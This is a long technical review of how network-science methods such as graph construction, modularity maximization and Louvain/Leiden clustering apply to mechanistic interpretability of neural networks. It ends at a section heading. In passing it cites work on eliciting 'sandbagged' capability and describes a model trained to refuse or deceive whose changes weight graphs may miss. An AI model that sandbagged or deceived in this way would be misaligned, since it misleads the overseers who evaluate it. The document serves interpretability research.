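# Network science methods in mechanistic interpretability and the assumptions behind them

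## What network science offers to people who study neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Network science, an older field, studies systems that can be drawn as graphs, such as friendships, power grids, and the wiring of a brain. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between them. Since about 2017, some researchers have treated the parts of a neural network as nodes and the connections between them as edges, each weighted by its strength, and then applied methods that network scientists developed for other graphs. They aim to find parts that belong together, or parts that matter more than the rest, in models far too large to read through by hand. However, every one of these methods makes assumptions about the graph, and neural networks break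 several of those assumptions.

### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and applies a fixed rule to the total to get its activation. One common rule, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer's only inputs are the activations of the layer before. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

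Suppose a picture has four pixels, two above and two below, each with the value 1 if bright and 0 if dark. A middle layer has two neurons. The "top" neuron gives a weight of 1 to each upper pixel and −1 to each lower one, and the "bottom" neuron has the same weights with the signs reversed. A single output neuron adds the two activations. If the upper row is bright and the lower row dark, the top neuron's total is 2 and the bottom neuron's is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 2. Swapping the rows also gives 2, and a uniformly bright picture gives 0. This network detects a horizontal boundary between light and dark. As a graph, it has seven nodes and ten edges.

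Larger networks have a few more kinds of parts. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, many neurons apply the same weights at different places in the picture. Researchers usually treat such a set of neurons, called a channel, as one unit. A language model reads a text (the prompt) as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network much like the one above. When people speak of a language model's neurons, they mean those in the MLPs.

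Researchers can learn what part of a network contributes through ablation, which means setting that part's activation to zero or another fixed value, running the network again and looking at what changes. With the top neuron at zero, the four-pixel network no longer reacts to a bright upper row but still reacts to a bright lower row. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applies ablation to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with about eight billion weights. After the words "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. With six particular neurons at zero, the top prediction becomes "crucial", which cannot follow "an". Ablating six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. Ablating any one of the original six does too, so a researcher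 who tested neurons one at a time would probably have missed them.

### Features and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing in the input. Image models, for instance, contain neurons that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and fragments of program code.

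A popular explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature, in their account, is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. Their working definition is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote its own neuron, though they call this slightly circular and concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They argue that in an actual network, a feature is a direction. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons form a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a feature corresponds to a particular combination of neurons whose activations rise together. A neuron that responds to only one thing is the special case where the combination contains a single neuron.

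A layer with *n* dimensions can represent more than *n* features if each feature is often absent, even though only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

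Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even when the neighbour is absent. This false signal is called interference. A ReLU with a suitable negative constant removes it but also makes true readings too low. Rare features seldom occur together, so their errors seldom add up. Superposition is useful when features are rare, and most of the things a language model has to represent are rare.

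Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Both causes create the same problem for graph methods, because most clustering methods put each node in exactly one group, and a polysemantic neuron may belong in several.

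One response is to stop using neurons as the units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce one layer's activations after passing them through a much wider middle layer, where a constraint keeps nearly all units at zero. Each unit in the wide layer has a corresponding direction in the original activation space, which is a candidate feature. A transcoder has a similar structure, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it as a network that approximates the output of an MLP with a combination of a few feature directions. Because it predicts the MLP's output from its input, it can stand in for that step of the computation, and researchers use it to trace how one feature influences another.

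These tools do not reduce the number of parts. Shi and colleagues mention a sparse autoencoder for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, about 12 million of which are live. They warn against treating such a number as a count of the model's features, because the researcher chooses the number of units, many of which probably overlap.

Neurons may still be suitable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) then compared 13 public transcoders with the underlying models and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These copies account for over half of all feature activity in late layers but are much less common in early layers.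 Transcoders were still clearly better at representing very specific patterns. When tested on given pairs of words, the best transcoder feature responded to the pair in about three quarters of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A graph of neurons is therefore more defensible at the end of 2026 than it seemed in 2022, at least for the later layers.

### Groups and short lists

Whichever units researchers choose, there are too many to study one by one. Filan (2024) notes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that the largest models have trillions of weights and that a neuron can have connections to more than 10,000 others. He compares networks to computer programs, which programmers can understand even when they are long because each module makes sense by itself. If a network also had modules, researchers could study them separately and then combine the results. Otherwise,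 they would need to understand a large share of the network to understand any one part.

Researchers therefore want groups of parts they can study apart from the rest or, failing that, a short list of parts to study first. Network science has methods for both, most of which fall into four families.

Modularity maximization divides the nodes into groups, or communities, to maximize how much the total edge weight inside the groups exceeds the weight expected in a random graph. The random graph shares some properties with the real one, and the result depends on which random graph one chooses.

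Spectral clustering looks for groups of nodes with little edge weight leading out of them. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph to give each node a position in space, so that strongly linked nodes are close together, and then clusters the positions.

A stochastic block model generates random graphs in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on which groups the nodes belong to. Fitting the model to a real graph means finding the groups that make the observed edges most probable. Nodes in the same group may have similar links to nodes outside it and no links to each other.

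Centrality measures score each node by its position in the graph, for example by the total weight of its edges (its degree) or by how many of the shortest routes between other nodes run through it.

### Wiring and function

These methods use only a network's edges, so they don't measure what a group of parts does. Filan therefore splits modularity into structural separation and functional specialization, and a network is modular in the useful sense only if it has both. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first Berkeley paper on the subject, already made this distinction. It contrasts the network scientist's module, a set of nodes with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest, with the dictionary's module, a part that performs a specific function.

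Dense wiring and a shared job can each occur without the other. If some weights in a layer are much larger than others, some division into groups will look good even if the large weights are placed at random. Parts of a network can also share a job without any wiring between them. Shilov and colleagues cite a set of 28 neurons that together carry out addition in base 10 inside Llama-3.1-8B. All 28 are in the same layer, and neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other, so a graph of the weights has no edges within the group.

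A common method of turning weights into edges keeps their size but discards their sign, which can also mislead. In the four-pixel network, it makes the top and bottom neurons indistinguishable even though they respond to opposite pictures, because both have edges of strength 1 to the same four pixels and the same output.

Evidence about function has to come from outside the graph, usually from ablation. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of neurons that spectral clustering found in image classifiers with random groups of the same size from the same layer. It measured how much accuracy the network lost without each group ("importance") and how consistently the group's neurons were associated with some property of the input ("coherence"). Unusually important groups were more common than chance predicts, but on average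 the groups were not always more important than random ones. This modest result suggests that wiring is a clue to function that can help researchers decide where to look, but that clustering alone proves little about what the groups do. In the rest of this report, a community is a group that a method found in a graph, and a functional module is a group that an intervention has shown to do an identifiable job.

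### A short history

Most community detection relies on the assumption that there are more edges inside a group than between groups, as with circles of friends. This assumption fails for layered neural networks, which have no edges within a layer. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) instead goes through the network layer by layer and groups units that have similar connections to the layers on either side.

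In 2020 and 2021, a team at the University of California, Berkeley applied spectral clustering to neural networks. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used only the trained weights and found that trained networks often divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights. Later that year, Hod and colleagues studied whether such groups serve any function.

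Work on superposition and sparse autoencoders then shifted attention from neurons to features, and graph methods returned in studies of language models. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, analysed communities of modules, and *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) looked explicitly for functional modules. In the largest effort so far, Shilov and colleagues (November 2026) built a graph of neurons from ten million prompts and tested the resulting communities by ablation.

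Like interpretability researchers after them, neuroscientists began with single cells and lesions, found cells that respond to mixtures of things, and then turned to graphs of the whole brain. They have argued for two decades about which random graph is the right baseline for those graphs. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous workshop submission that reports no experiments of its own, describes the parallel. Neuroscientists distinguish structural connectivity (physical wiring), functional connectivity (activity that rises and falls together) and effective connectivity (the influence of one region on another). The counterparts in a neural network are the weights, the correlations between activations, and the effects measured by intervening or estimated from derivatives. The term "functional connectivity" can mislead, because it refers only to correlation and does not show that the regions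 share a function.

The anonymous submission advises that before clustering, a researcher must declare which parts of the model are the nodes, how effects become edges, which prompts the graph comes from, which random graph serves as the baseline, and what behaviour the graph should help to predict. Without those declarations, it argues, a finding of modularity mostly reflects the researcher's choices in preparing the data. The advice is easy to follow and seems right, since a single model can yield many different graphs.

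## Turning a model into a graph

A clustering method needs an explicit list of nodes and a number for each pair of them. Textbook diagrams of neural networks use neurons as nodes and weights as edges, but a trained model allows several reasonable choices of both. Even the same nodes can be connected in different ways. For example, *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) builds two aligned graphs over a single filtered set of features.

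The researcher records the edge weights in an adjacency matrix, a table *A* whose entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from node *i* to node *j*. A clustering method cannot recover anything the researcher left out of this table.

### Choosing the nodes

Candidate nodes range from whole MLPs and attention heads down to channels, single neurons and features. Large nodes keep the graph small, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that a large component plays many unrelated roles across different texts. Smaller nodes have problems too, since neurons can be polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that attention heads and convolutional filters also often fail to match functional roles, and that researchers who treat the choice of unit as purely empirical may be relying on unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation.

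Features come closer to having one role each, but they depend on the autoencoder that produced them. *A Path Already Walked* cites work in which sparse autoencoders produced inconsistent features across training runs. Two researchers who train their own autoencoders on the same layer may therefore get different nodes.

A feature graph can also describe a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. When they study a single prompt, they add error nodes, which hold whatever the features miss. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain where their contents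 come from.

Researchers must also decide what to include in the graph. Filan and colleagues include the input pixels and the outputs for simple layered networks, but only the channels of the hidden convolutional layers for convolutional networks. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a node is a feature at one token position, so the same feature can appear several times.

### Edges from weights

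In a simple layered network, structural connectivity gives an obvious edge between two neurons in adjacent layers, which is the weight connecting them. Filan and colleagues use the absolute value of this weight and leave out the biases, the constants added to each neuron's total input. A neuron that never becomes active because its bias is very negative therefore has the same edges as a frequently active neuron with the same weights.

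In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects each pair of channels, so each grid must be reduced to one number to give an edge weight. Filan and colleagues add up the absolute values in the grid. They also tried the square root of the sum of squares and got similar results. With either method, a grid that detects vertical lines and a grid that blurs the picture can give the same edge weight.

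Language models are harder to turn into graphs. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. An MLP neuron has weights that read from the stream and weights that write to it, but no weight connects it to a neuron in another layer.

A researcher can construct such a connection by taking the dot product of the direction that one neuron writes and the direction that a later neuron reads. This "virtual weight" exists for every pair of neurons in different layers, however far apart, and is almost never exactly zero. It omits the effects of attention heads, which may copy and transform the first neuron's output, and of normalization steps, which rescale the stream by an amount that depends on the input. Ameisen and colleagues studied similar weights between transcoder features. Interference between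 features often made these weights harder to interpret than graphs of single prompts, but they helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

### Edges from activity

Functional connectivity avoids the residual-stream problem because a researcher can compare the activations of any two parts of the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) places the work of Hod and colleagues among the early clustering papers that used correlations between activations instead of weights.

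For features, which are inactive most of the time, co-activation is an alternative to correlation. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* compares features in different layers of GPT-2 using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of times two features are active together divided by the number of times at least one is active. This similarity can be high only if the two features are about equally common. If one feature is active on 10 tokens and another is active on those 10 and 990 more, their similarity is only 0.01, even though the first is never active without the second.

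A strong edge of this kind may connect two copies of the same feature, so it does not always mean that the model computed one feature from the other. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that many features pass through from the previous layer.

More fundamentally, correlation cannot distinguish a direct link from a common cause. Suppose neurons A and B each copy neuron C and add independent noise, where C and the noise terms all have a variance of 1. The correlation between A and B is 0.5, though neither affects the other. In a language model, the input text is a common cause of nearly all activations. A French sentence activates many parts that respond to French, whether or not they affect each other.

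One remedy is to test whether A still helps to predict B once all the other nodes are known. For variables with a joint normal distribution, the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) shows this, because a zero entry means that the two variables are independent given the rest. With the variables in the order C, A, B, the covariance matrix in the example is [[1, 1, 1], [1, 2, 1], [1, 1, 2]], and its inverse is [[3, −1, −1], [−1, 1, 0], [−1, 0, 1]]. The entry for A and B is zero, so the link between them is removed, while the links from C to A and B remain.

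*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* applies this idea to a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Inverting a matrix that large is impractical, so the author first looked for correlated pairs of features, then used the LASSO to predict each feature from the ones correlated with it. The LASSO is a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The author drew an edge between two features only if each helped to predict the other, and repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of web text, each time with a shuffled copy as a control.

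The edges that appeared in all 30 samples joined 227 features. Some formed small separate groups with an obvious theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". The largest group had 98 features, and the communities inside it were less clean. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which uses a similar method, reports that neither raw correlations nor the similarity of the features' directions explains its graphs well. The method therefore seems to produce different graphs from those that correlation would give.

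The method only approximates a precision graph because, according to the post, feature activations are not normally distributed. It also does not produce causal graphs. Features in a single layer do not act on each other, but two of them can still be joined by an edge because they share a cause in an earlier layer. In a graph that spans several layers, a shared effect can also produce an edge. If A and B are independent and C is their sum, then for a given value of C, a high A implies a low B, so the method adds an edge between A and B even though they are unrelated.

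### Edges from effects

Effective connectivity requires an intervention or an estimate of one. In activation patching, a researcher saves a part's activation from one prompt, inserts it while the model runs on another prompt, and measures what changes. Path patching restricts the change to the route between two chosen parts, which gives a directed edge. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes how researchers first did this by hand and then automated the search. Patching scales poorly, since testing every pairing of 1,000 earlier parts with 1,000 later parts on 100 prompts would take about 100 million measurements. Researchers therefore also developed attribution patching, which estimates the effects from derivatives.

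*A Path Already Walked* computes another estimate from derivatives. It squares the derivative of each later activation with respect to each earlier one (the entries of the Jacobian), sums the squares for the two components of interest, and averages over the prompts. The paper calls this a local proxy, not an intervention. The two can differ. For example, a ReLU neuron whose total input is −0.1 has a derivative of zero, so it receives no edge on that prompt, even though a patch that raised the input by 1 would turn it on.

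The paper's example is a neuron in a gated MLP, a type common in recent language models. It has two lists of input weights, *p* and *q*. Its activation is φ(*g*) · *u*, where *g* is the sum of the inputs weighted by *p*, *u* is the sum weighted by *q*, and φ is a function similar to the ReLU. The derivative of the activation with respect to the input is φ′(*g*) · *u* · *p* + φ(*g*) · *q*. If φ is the ReLU, the derivative is 3*p* + 2*q* when *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, but zero whenever *g* is negative. The same weights give different edges on different inputs, so neither list alone can be treated as the neuron's incoming weights.

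Ameisen and colleagues use attribution, fixing the attention patterns and normalization at their values on one prompt so that one feature affects another's total input linearly. Each edge equals the earlier feature's activation times a virtual weight, which sums all the linear routes between the two features, directly through the residual stream and through attention heads. A feature's incoming edges then add up to its total input. When they changed features in the original model, the effects generally agreed with these graphs, with some deviations.

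Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph's edges do not record how each word affects where the attention heads attend. For example, given the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by "(N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths to this output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend.

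### Rescaling a neuron

The edge weights in a weight graph can change greatly while the network computes exactly the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation 10 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. Any positive number works in place of 10, and each hidden neuron can have a different one.

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, with both weight matrices equal to [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]. The first input mostly feeds the first hidden neuron, which mostly feeds the first output, and the second input, hidden neuron and output are connected in the same way. The first hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 0.9 and 0.1, so its degree, the sum of these weights, is 2. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights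 by 10 gives incoming weights of 9 and 1, outgoing weights of 0.09 and 0.01, and a degree of 10.1.

The neighbours' strongest edges also change. The second input now has a stronger edge to the first hidden neuron (1) than to the second (0.9). The first output's edges to the two hidden neurons were 0.9 and 0.1, and are now 0.09 and 0.1. The graph had two clear groups but is now dominated by one neuron, so its normalized cut changes too.

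Other kinds of edge react differently to the same rescaling:

| Edge weight | First input to rescaled neuron | Rescaled neuron to first output |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Correlation or co-activation | unchanged | unchanged |
| Attribution (activation × weight) | × 10 | unchanged |
| Squared derivative | × 100 | ÷ 100 |
| Patching effect on the model's output | unchanged | unchanged |

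Filan and colleagues describe a normalization that removes this freedom. They go through the hidden layers in order, scale each neuron's incoming weights and bias to a combined Euclidean norm of √2, and divide its outgoing weights by the same scaling factor. In the example, both versions of the first hidden neuron then have a degree of 2.20. The choice of √2 is a convention, however. A norm of 1 would give a degree of 2.01 and a different balance between incoming and outgoing edges.

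They introduced this step for experiments in which they trained networks to be easier to cluster. Otherwise, training could have lowered the score by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular. They do not include the step when they define the graph for ordinary trained networks. Those networks are probably less lopsided than the example, especially if training penalized large squared weights, since that penalty is lowest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. But a researcher who reports degrees from raw weights should at least check that the results survive normalization.

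Another option is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the sending neuron's activation and divide it by the standard deviation of the receiving neuron's total input. This also removes the freedom to rescale the weights, but it requires data, so the graph no longer comes from the weights alone.

Some plausible normalizations fail to remove the effect of rescaling. If a researcher divides each neuron's incoming weights by their sum, the first output gets 90% of its incoming weight from the first hidden neuron in the original network but 47% in the rescaled copy. Batch normalization, a step in many convolutional networks that standardizes each channel and then multiplies it by a learned factor, helps only partly. Filan and colleagues include both operations in their edge weights, which cancels any rescaling of the channel's own filter. But one could still rescale the network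 by multiplying the learned factor and the constant added after it by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10.

### Sign and direction

Most clustering methods expect edge weights of zero or more, so researchers often take absolute values. Suppose two hidden neurons each receive the same input with a weight of 1 and pass their activations to the same output with weights of +5 and −5. Their contributions always cancel, so the input has no effect on the output. But in the graph of absolute weights, the output has a degree of 10 and looks closely tied to the input.

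Adding the signed values can also hide influences. An attribution edge sums many routes between two features, so a route that contributes +5 and another that contributes −5 cancel and leave no edge, even though blocking either would have an effect. The same happens when a researcher averages over prompts and an influence is positive on half of them and negative on the rest. *A Path Already Walked* advises researchers either to state how they turned signed values into non-negative ones or to build separate graphs for the positive and negative values.

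In gated MLPs, even the sign of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Reversing the signs of a neuron's *q* weights and outgoing weights leaves the model's function the same but flips the sign of that neuron's correlation with every other neuron. A negative correlation between two neurons therefore does not mean they work against each other.

Direction is easier to keep, but many methods discard it. Information in a network moves only forwards, yet Filan and colleagues give each edge the same weight in both directions, and correlations have no direction. In an undirected graph, a neuron that reads from many others and writes to few can look the same as one that does the reverse. The degree of 10.1 in the example does not show that 10 of it is incoming. Two inputs to the same neuron also become connected by a two-step path, although nothing passes from one to the other. *A Path Already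 Walked* allows researchers to make a directed graph undirected but insists that they say so.

### Thresholds

Correlation gives almost every pair of nodes an edge, and 131,000 features form more than 8 billion pairs. Researchers usually keep only some edges, and the cutoff can determine the result. Before rescaling, a cutoff of 0.5 splits the two-neuron example into two separate chains, each with an input, a hidden neuron and an output. After rescaling, the same cutoff still keeps four edges, but they connect both inputs, both hidden neurons and the second output, leaving the first output with no edges.

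The precision graphs from Gemma 2 show how much the choice matters on real data. The author found 204,609 edges that appeared in at least one of the 30 samples, but estimated from shuffled controls that about 96% of them were due to chance. Requiring an edge to appear in at least two samples left 57,047 edges, with an estimated 3.5% due to chance. Requiring it to appear in all 30 left 302. Both of these stricter requirements are defensible, but the two-sample graph has nearly 200 times as many edges as the 30-sample graph.

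A fixed cutoff also makes models hard to compare, because a model with larger weights keeps more edges. *A Path Already Walked* favors keeping the same share of edges in each graph instead, though a model with few strong edges then keeps some weak ones to reach that share. The paper also calls for a rule for pairs of nodes that no longer have a path between them, since some statistics depend on path length.

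Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that contribute most to a chosen output token. Their graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, and this pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by only 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Because it describes one prediction, any communities in it are groups that matter for that prediction.

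In many of their experiments, Filan and colleagues pruned the network during training until 90% of its weights were gone. Unlike ignoring small edges after training, this allowed the remaining weights to adapt to the removals. The resulting graph accurately describes the pruned network but may give little information about the network before pruning.

### Prompts

All edges except those from weights depend on the inputs the researcher chose. In the four-pixel network of the previous section, suppose that half of the pictures have only a bright upper row and half only a bright lower row. The "top" and "bottom" neurons are then never active together, and their correlation is −1. If instead 98% of the pictures are uniformly bright, 1% have only a bright upper row and 1% only a bright lower row, the correlation in the same network is about −0.01.

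*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* found that graphs built from language models similarly depend on the dataset. It compared graphs from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with graphs from WMDP-bio, a biology dataset. Some structure appeared in both, and some in only one. A community found in web text might therefore be absent on medical questions, so researchers need to test more than one dataset before making claims about the model in general.

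Weight graphs avoid this problem, but they can miss changes in behaviour for the same reason. *A Path Already Walked* describes a model that further training has taught to refuse or deceive. If most of the weights barely move, comparing them before and after training may show little, even though the model now uses different routes on relevant prompts. Only functional or effective connectivity would then reveal the difference.

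### The graph contract

*A Path Already Walked* calls its list of declarations, given in the previous section, a "graph contract". The paper is listed as an anonymous submission in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Phongsakon Mark Konrad, an independent interpretability researcher, is probably an author, since Konrad's website lists the paper as a publication.

In the paper's example of a complete contract, the nodes are attention heads and the edges are directed, non-negative patching effects. The researcher fixes the share of edges to keep before calculating any statistic, then compares the statistic with its value in random graphs that have the same layer order and the same edge density between each pair of layers. The statistic must also help predict patching effects on data not used to build the graph. The claim fails if the statistic is no higher than in the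 random graphs, or if it predicts no better than a simple count of components.

The paper mainly warns that any of five choices by the analyst can change the results: how to construct the graph, where to set the threshold, whether to remove edge direction, which prompts to use, and which baseline to compare against. Three options for each choice would give 243 possible analyses of one model, and a researcher who tried enough of them would probably find one with impressive communities. The paper asks researchers to report how results vary with the threshold, distinguish signed from unsigned effects, and confirm findings on data other than the data that suggested them.

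The paper reports no experiments, so it cannot show which choices matter most in practice. It proposes a first test with two or three model families, one set of prompts and one type of node. The researcher would build one graph from patching effects and another from activations, then check whether either predicts behaviour better than the number of components does. A negative result would rule out the simplest claims about network structure before researchers develop more elaborate ones.

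## Modularity maximization on layered networks

Researchers most often divide a graph by looking for the partition with the highest modularity, written *Q*. Newman and Girvan introduced this score in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* to choose which split to keep, because their algorithm divided a network into smaller and smaller pieces. Others then began to search for high values of *Q* directly. The score compares a graph with a random one in which any two nodes can have an edge. In a layered neural network, most pairs of nodes cannot have an edge, so *Q* can be high even when there are no communities.

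### What Q measures

For a given partition,

*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σᵢⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*) δ(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, *k*ᵢ is the degree of node *i*, and *m* is the total weight of all edges. The factor δ(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count. The formula divides by 2*m* because the sum counts each edge twice, once as (*i*, *j*) and once as (*j*, *i*).

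The term *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* is the weight expected between *i* and *j* by chance. Cutting every edge of an unweighted graph in half and rejoining the loose ends at random gives the configuration model, which keeps the degree of every node but otherwise connects the nodes at random. There are 2*m* loose ends, and *k*ⱼ of them belong to node *j*, so each of node *i*'s *k*ᵢ ends has a chance of about *k*ⱼ/2*m* of joining one of them.

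Adding up the pairs one community at a time gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use by hand. *Q* is the sum, over all communities, of the share of all edge weight that lies inside the community minus the square of the community's share of the total degree. For example, two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges, three in each triangle and one between them, and each triangle has half of the total degree. Treating the triangles as communities gives *Q* = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one community gives 1 − 1 = 0.

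Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong communities typically have a modularity between about 0.3 and 0.7, and researchers often take a value above 0.3 as a sign of real communities. A fixed threshold is risky even for ordinary networks. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) points out that modularity values from different graphs are not comparable, because a larger graph has higher modularity than a smaller one with the same type of structure.

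### Louvain and Leiden

Finding the partition with the highest *Q* is NP-hard, so researchers use fast methods that aren't guaranteed to find it. The most popular has been the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) described in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It starts with each node in its own community and then goes through the nodes one by one. For each node, it calculates how much *Q* would change if the node joined each neighbour's community, and makes the best move if that move raises *Q*. Moving a lone node into a community raises *Q* if the weight of the node's edges to that community is greater than *k*ᵢ*K*/2*m*, where *K* is the community's total degree.

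When no single move helps, the algorithm turns each community into one node, adds up the edge weights between communities, and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when *Q* no longer rises. The result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues processed a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. They also divided the customers of a Belgian phone company into communities using only records of who called whom. In all but one of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 customers, over 85% of members shared one main language.

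Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious defect in the Louvain algorithm, which can produce disconnected communities. Suppose one node is the only link between two halves of a community. If that node moves to another community, the halves are no longer connected, but the remaining nodes may stay because most of their edges are inside their own half. Once the algorithm turns the community into a single node, it can't separate the halves. In six real networks, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised *Q*. Running Louvain again from its own result made disconnected communities more common, even though *Q* went up. Traag and colleagues warn that in biological or neurological networks, such communities can lead researchers to attribute a shared function to nodes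 that don't have one.

The Leiden algorithm, their replacement for Louvain, adds a refinement step. It splits each community into single nodes, then merges nodes within that community where their connections are strong enough. Each resulting group becomes a node in the next round, so groups from one community can still move into different communities. Every community that Leiden returns is connected. When run repeatedly, the algorithm converges to a partition in which moving any part of a community elsewhere would not raise *Q*. It was up to 20 times faster than Louvain on the same six networks.

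There is little reason to prefer Louvain to Leiden today, but Leiden only searches better for a high *Q*, so it cannot help if the partition with the highest *Q* is the wrong one. Known cases include the resolution limit, a tendency to merge small communities in large graphs (covered in a later section), and layered networks.

### Eight layers with nothing to find

If a network has eight layers of *n* units each, and every unit has an edge of weight 1 to every unit in the next layer, then all units in a layer have the same connections, so there are no communities to find.

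Between each pair of adjacent layers there are *n*² edges, or 7*n*² in total. The first and last layers each have a total degree of *n*², and the six others have 2*n*² each, which makes 14*n*². Now cut the network by depth into layers 1–3, 4–5 and 6–8. Five of the seven sets of edges lie inside a block, and the blocks have 5/14, 4/14 and 5/14 of the total degree. Therefore

*Q* = 5/7 − (25 + 16 + 25)/196 = 5/7 − 66/196 ≈ 0.38

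This is above the usual threshold of 0.3. Cutting the network in half between layers 4 and 5 gives 6/7 − 1/2, the same score as the two triangles. But dividing every layer into a left and a right half, which is roughly what a researcher looking for parallel pathways would want to test, gives 0.

The depth cuts score well because of the term *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*. For any two units in the six middle layers, it equals 2/7, whether they are in adjacent layers, in the same layer, or five layers apart. As a result, 76% of the chance weight falls on pairs that cannot be connected in this architecture. The other 24% falls on pairs in adjacent layers, where all the real edges are, so any block of consecutive layers looks unusually dense. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* describes a similar effect in regular lattices, which have high modularity partly because no node has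 links to distant ones.

The error grows with depth. A four-layer network split into two equal blocks of consecutive layers has a modularity of only 0.17, but a 32-layer network split into six blocks has a modularity of 0.67, near the top of Newman and Girvan's range.

The same error can hide real structure. Suppose the eight-layer network consists of two lanes with no edges between them, each containing half of the units in every layer. The correct partition has two communities and a *Q* of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Cutting both lanes between layers 4 and 5 gives four communities and raises *Q* to 6/7 − 1/4, or about 0.61, so a perfect search for the highest *Q* would split each lane in two.

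This objection is most serious for the weight graphs of simple layered and convolutional networks. In graphs of virtual weights or attributions, edges can skip layers, which makes the error smaller. If units in every two layers had equally strong edges between them, no partition would have modularity above 0. The objection does not apply to graphs of correlations, where any two parts can have an edge.

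### Bipartite and directed versions

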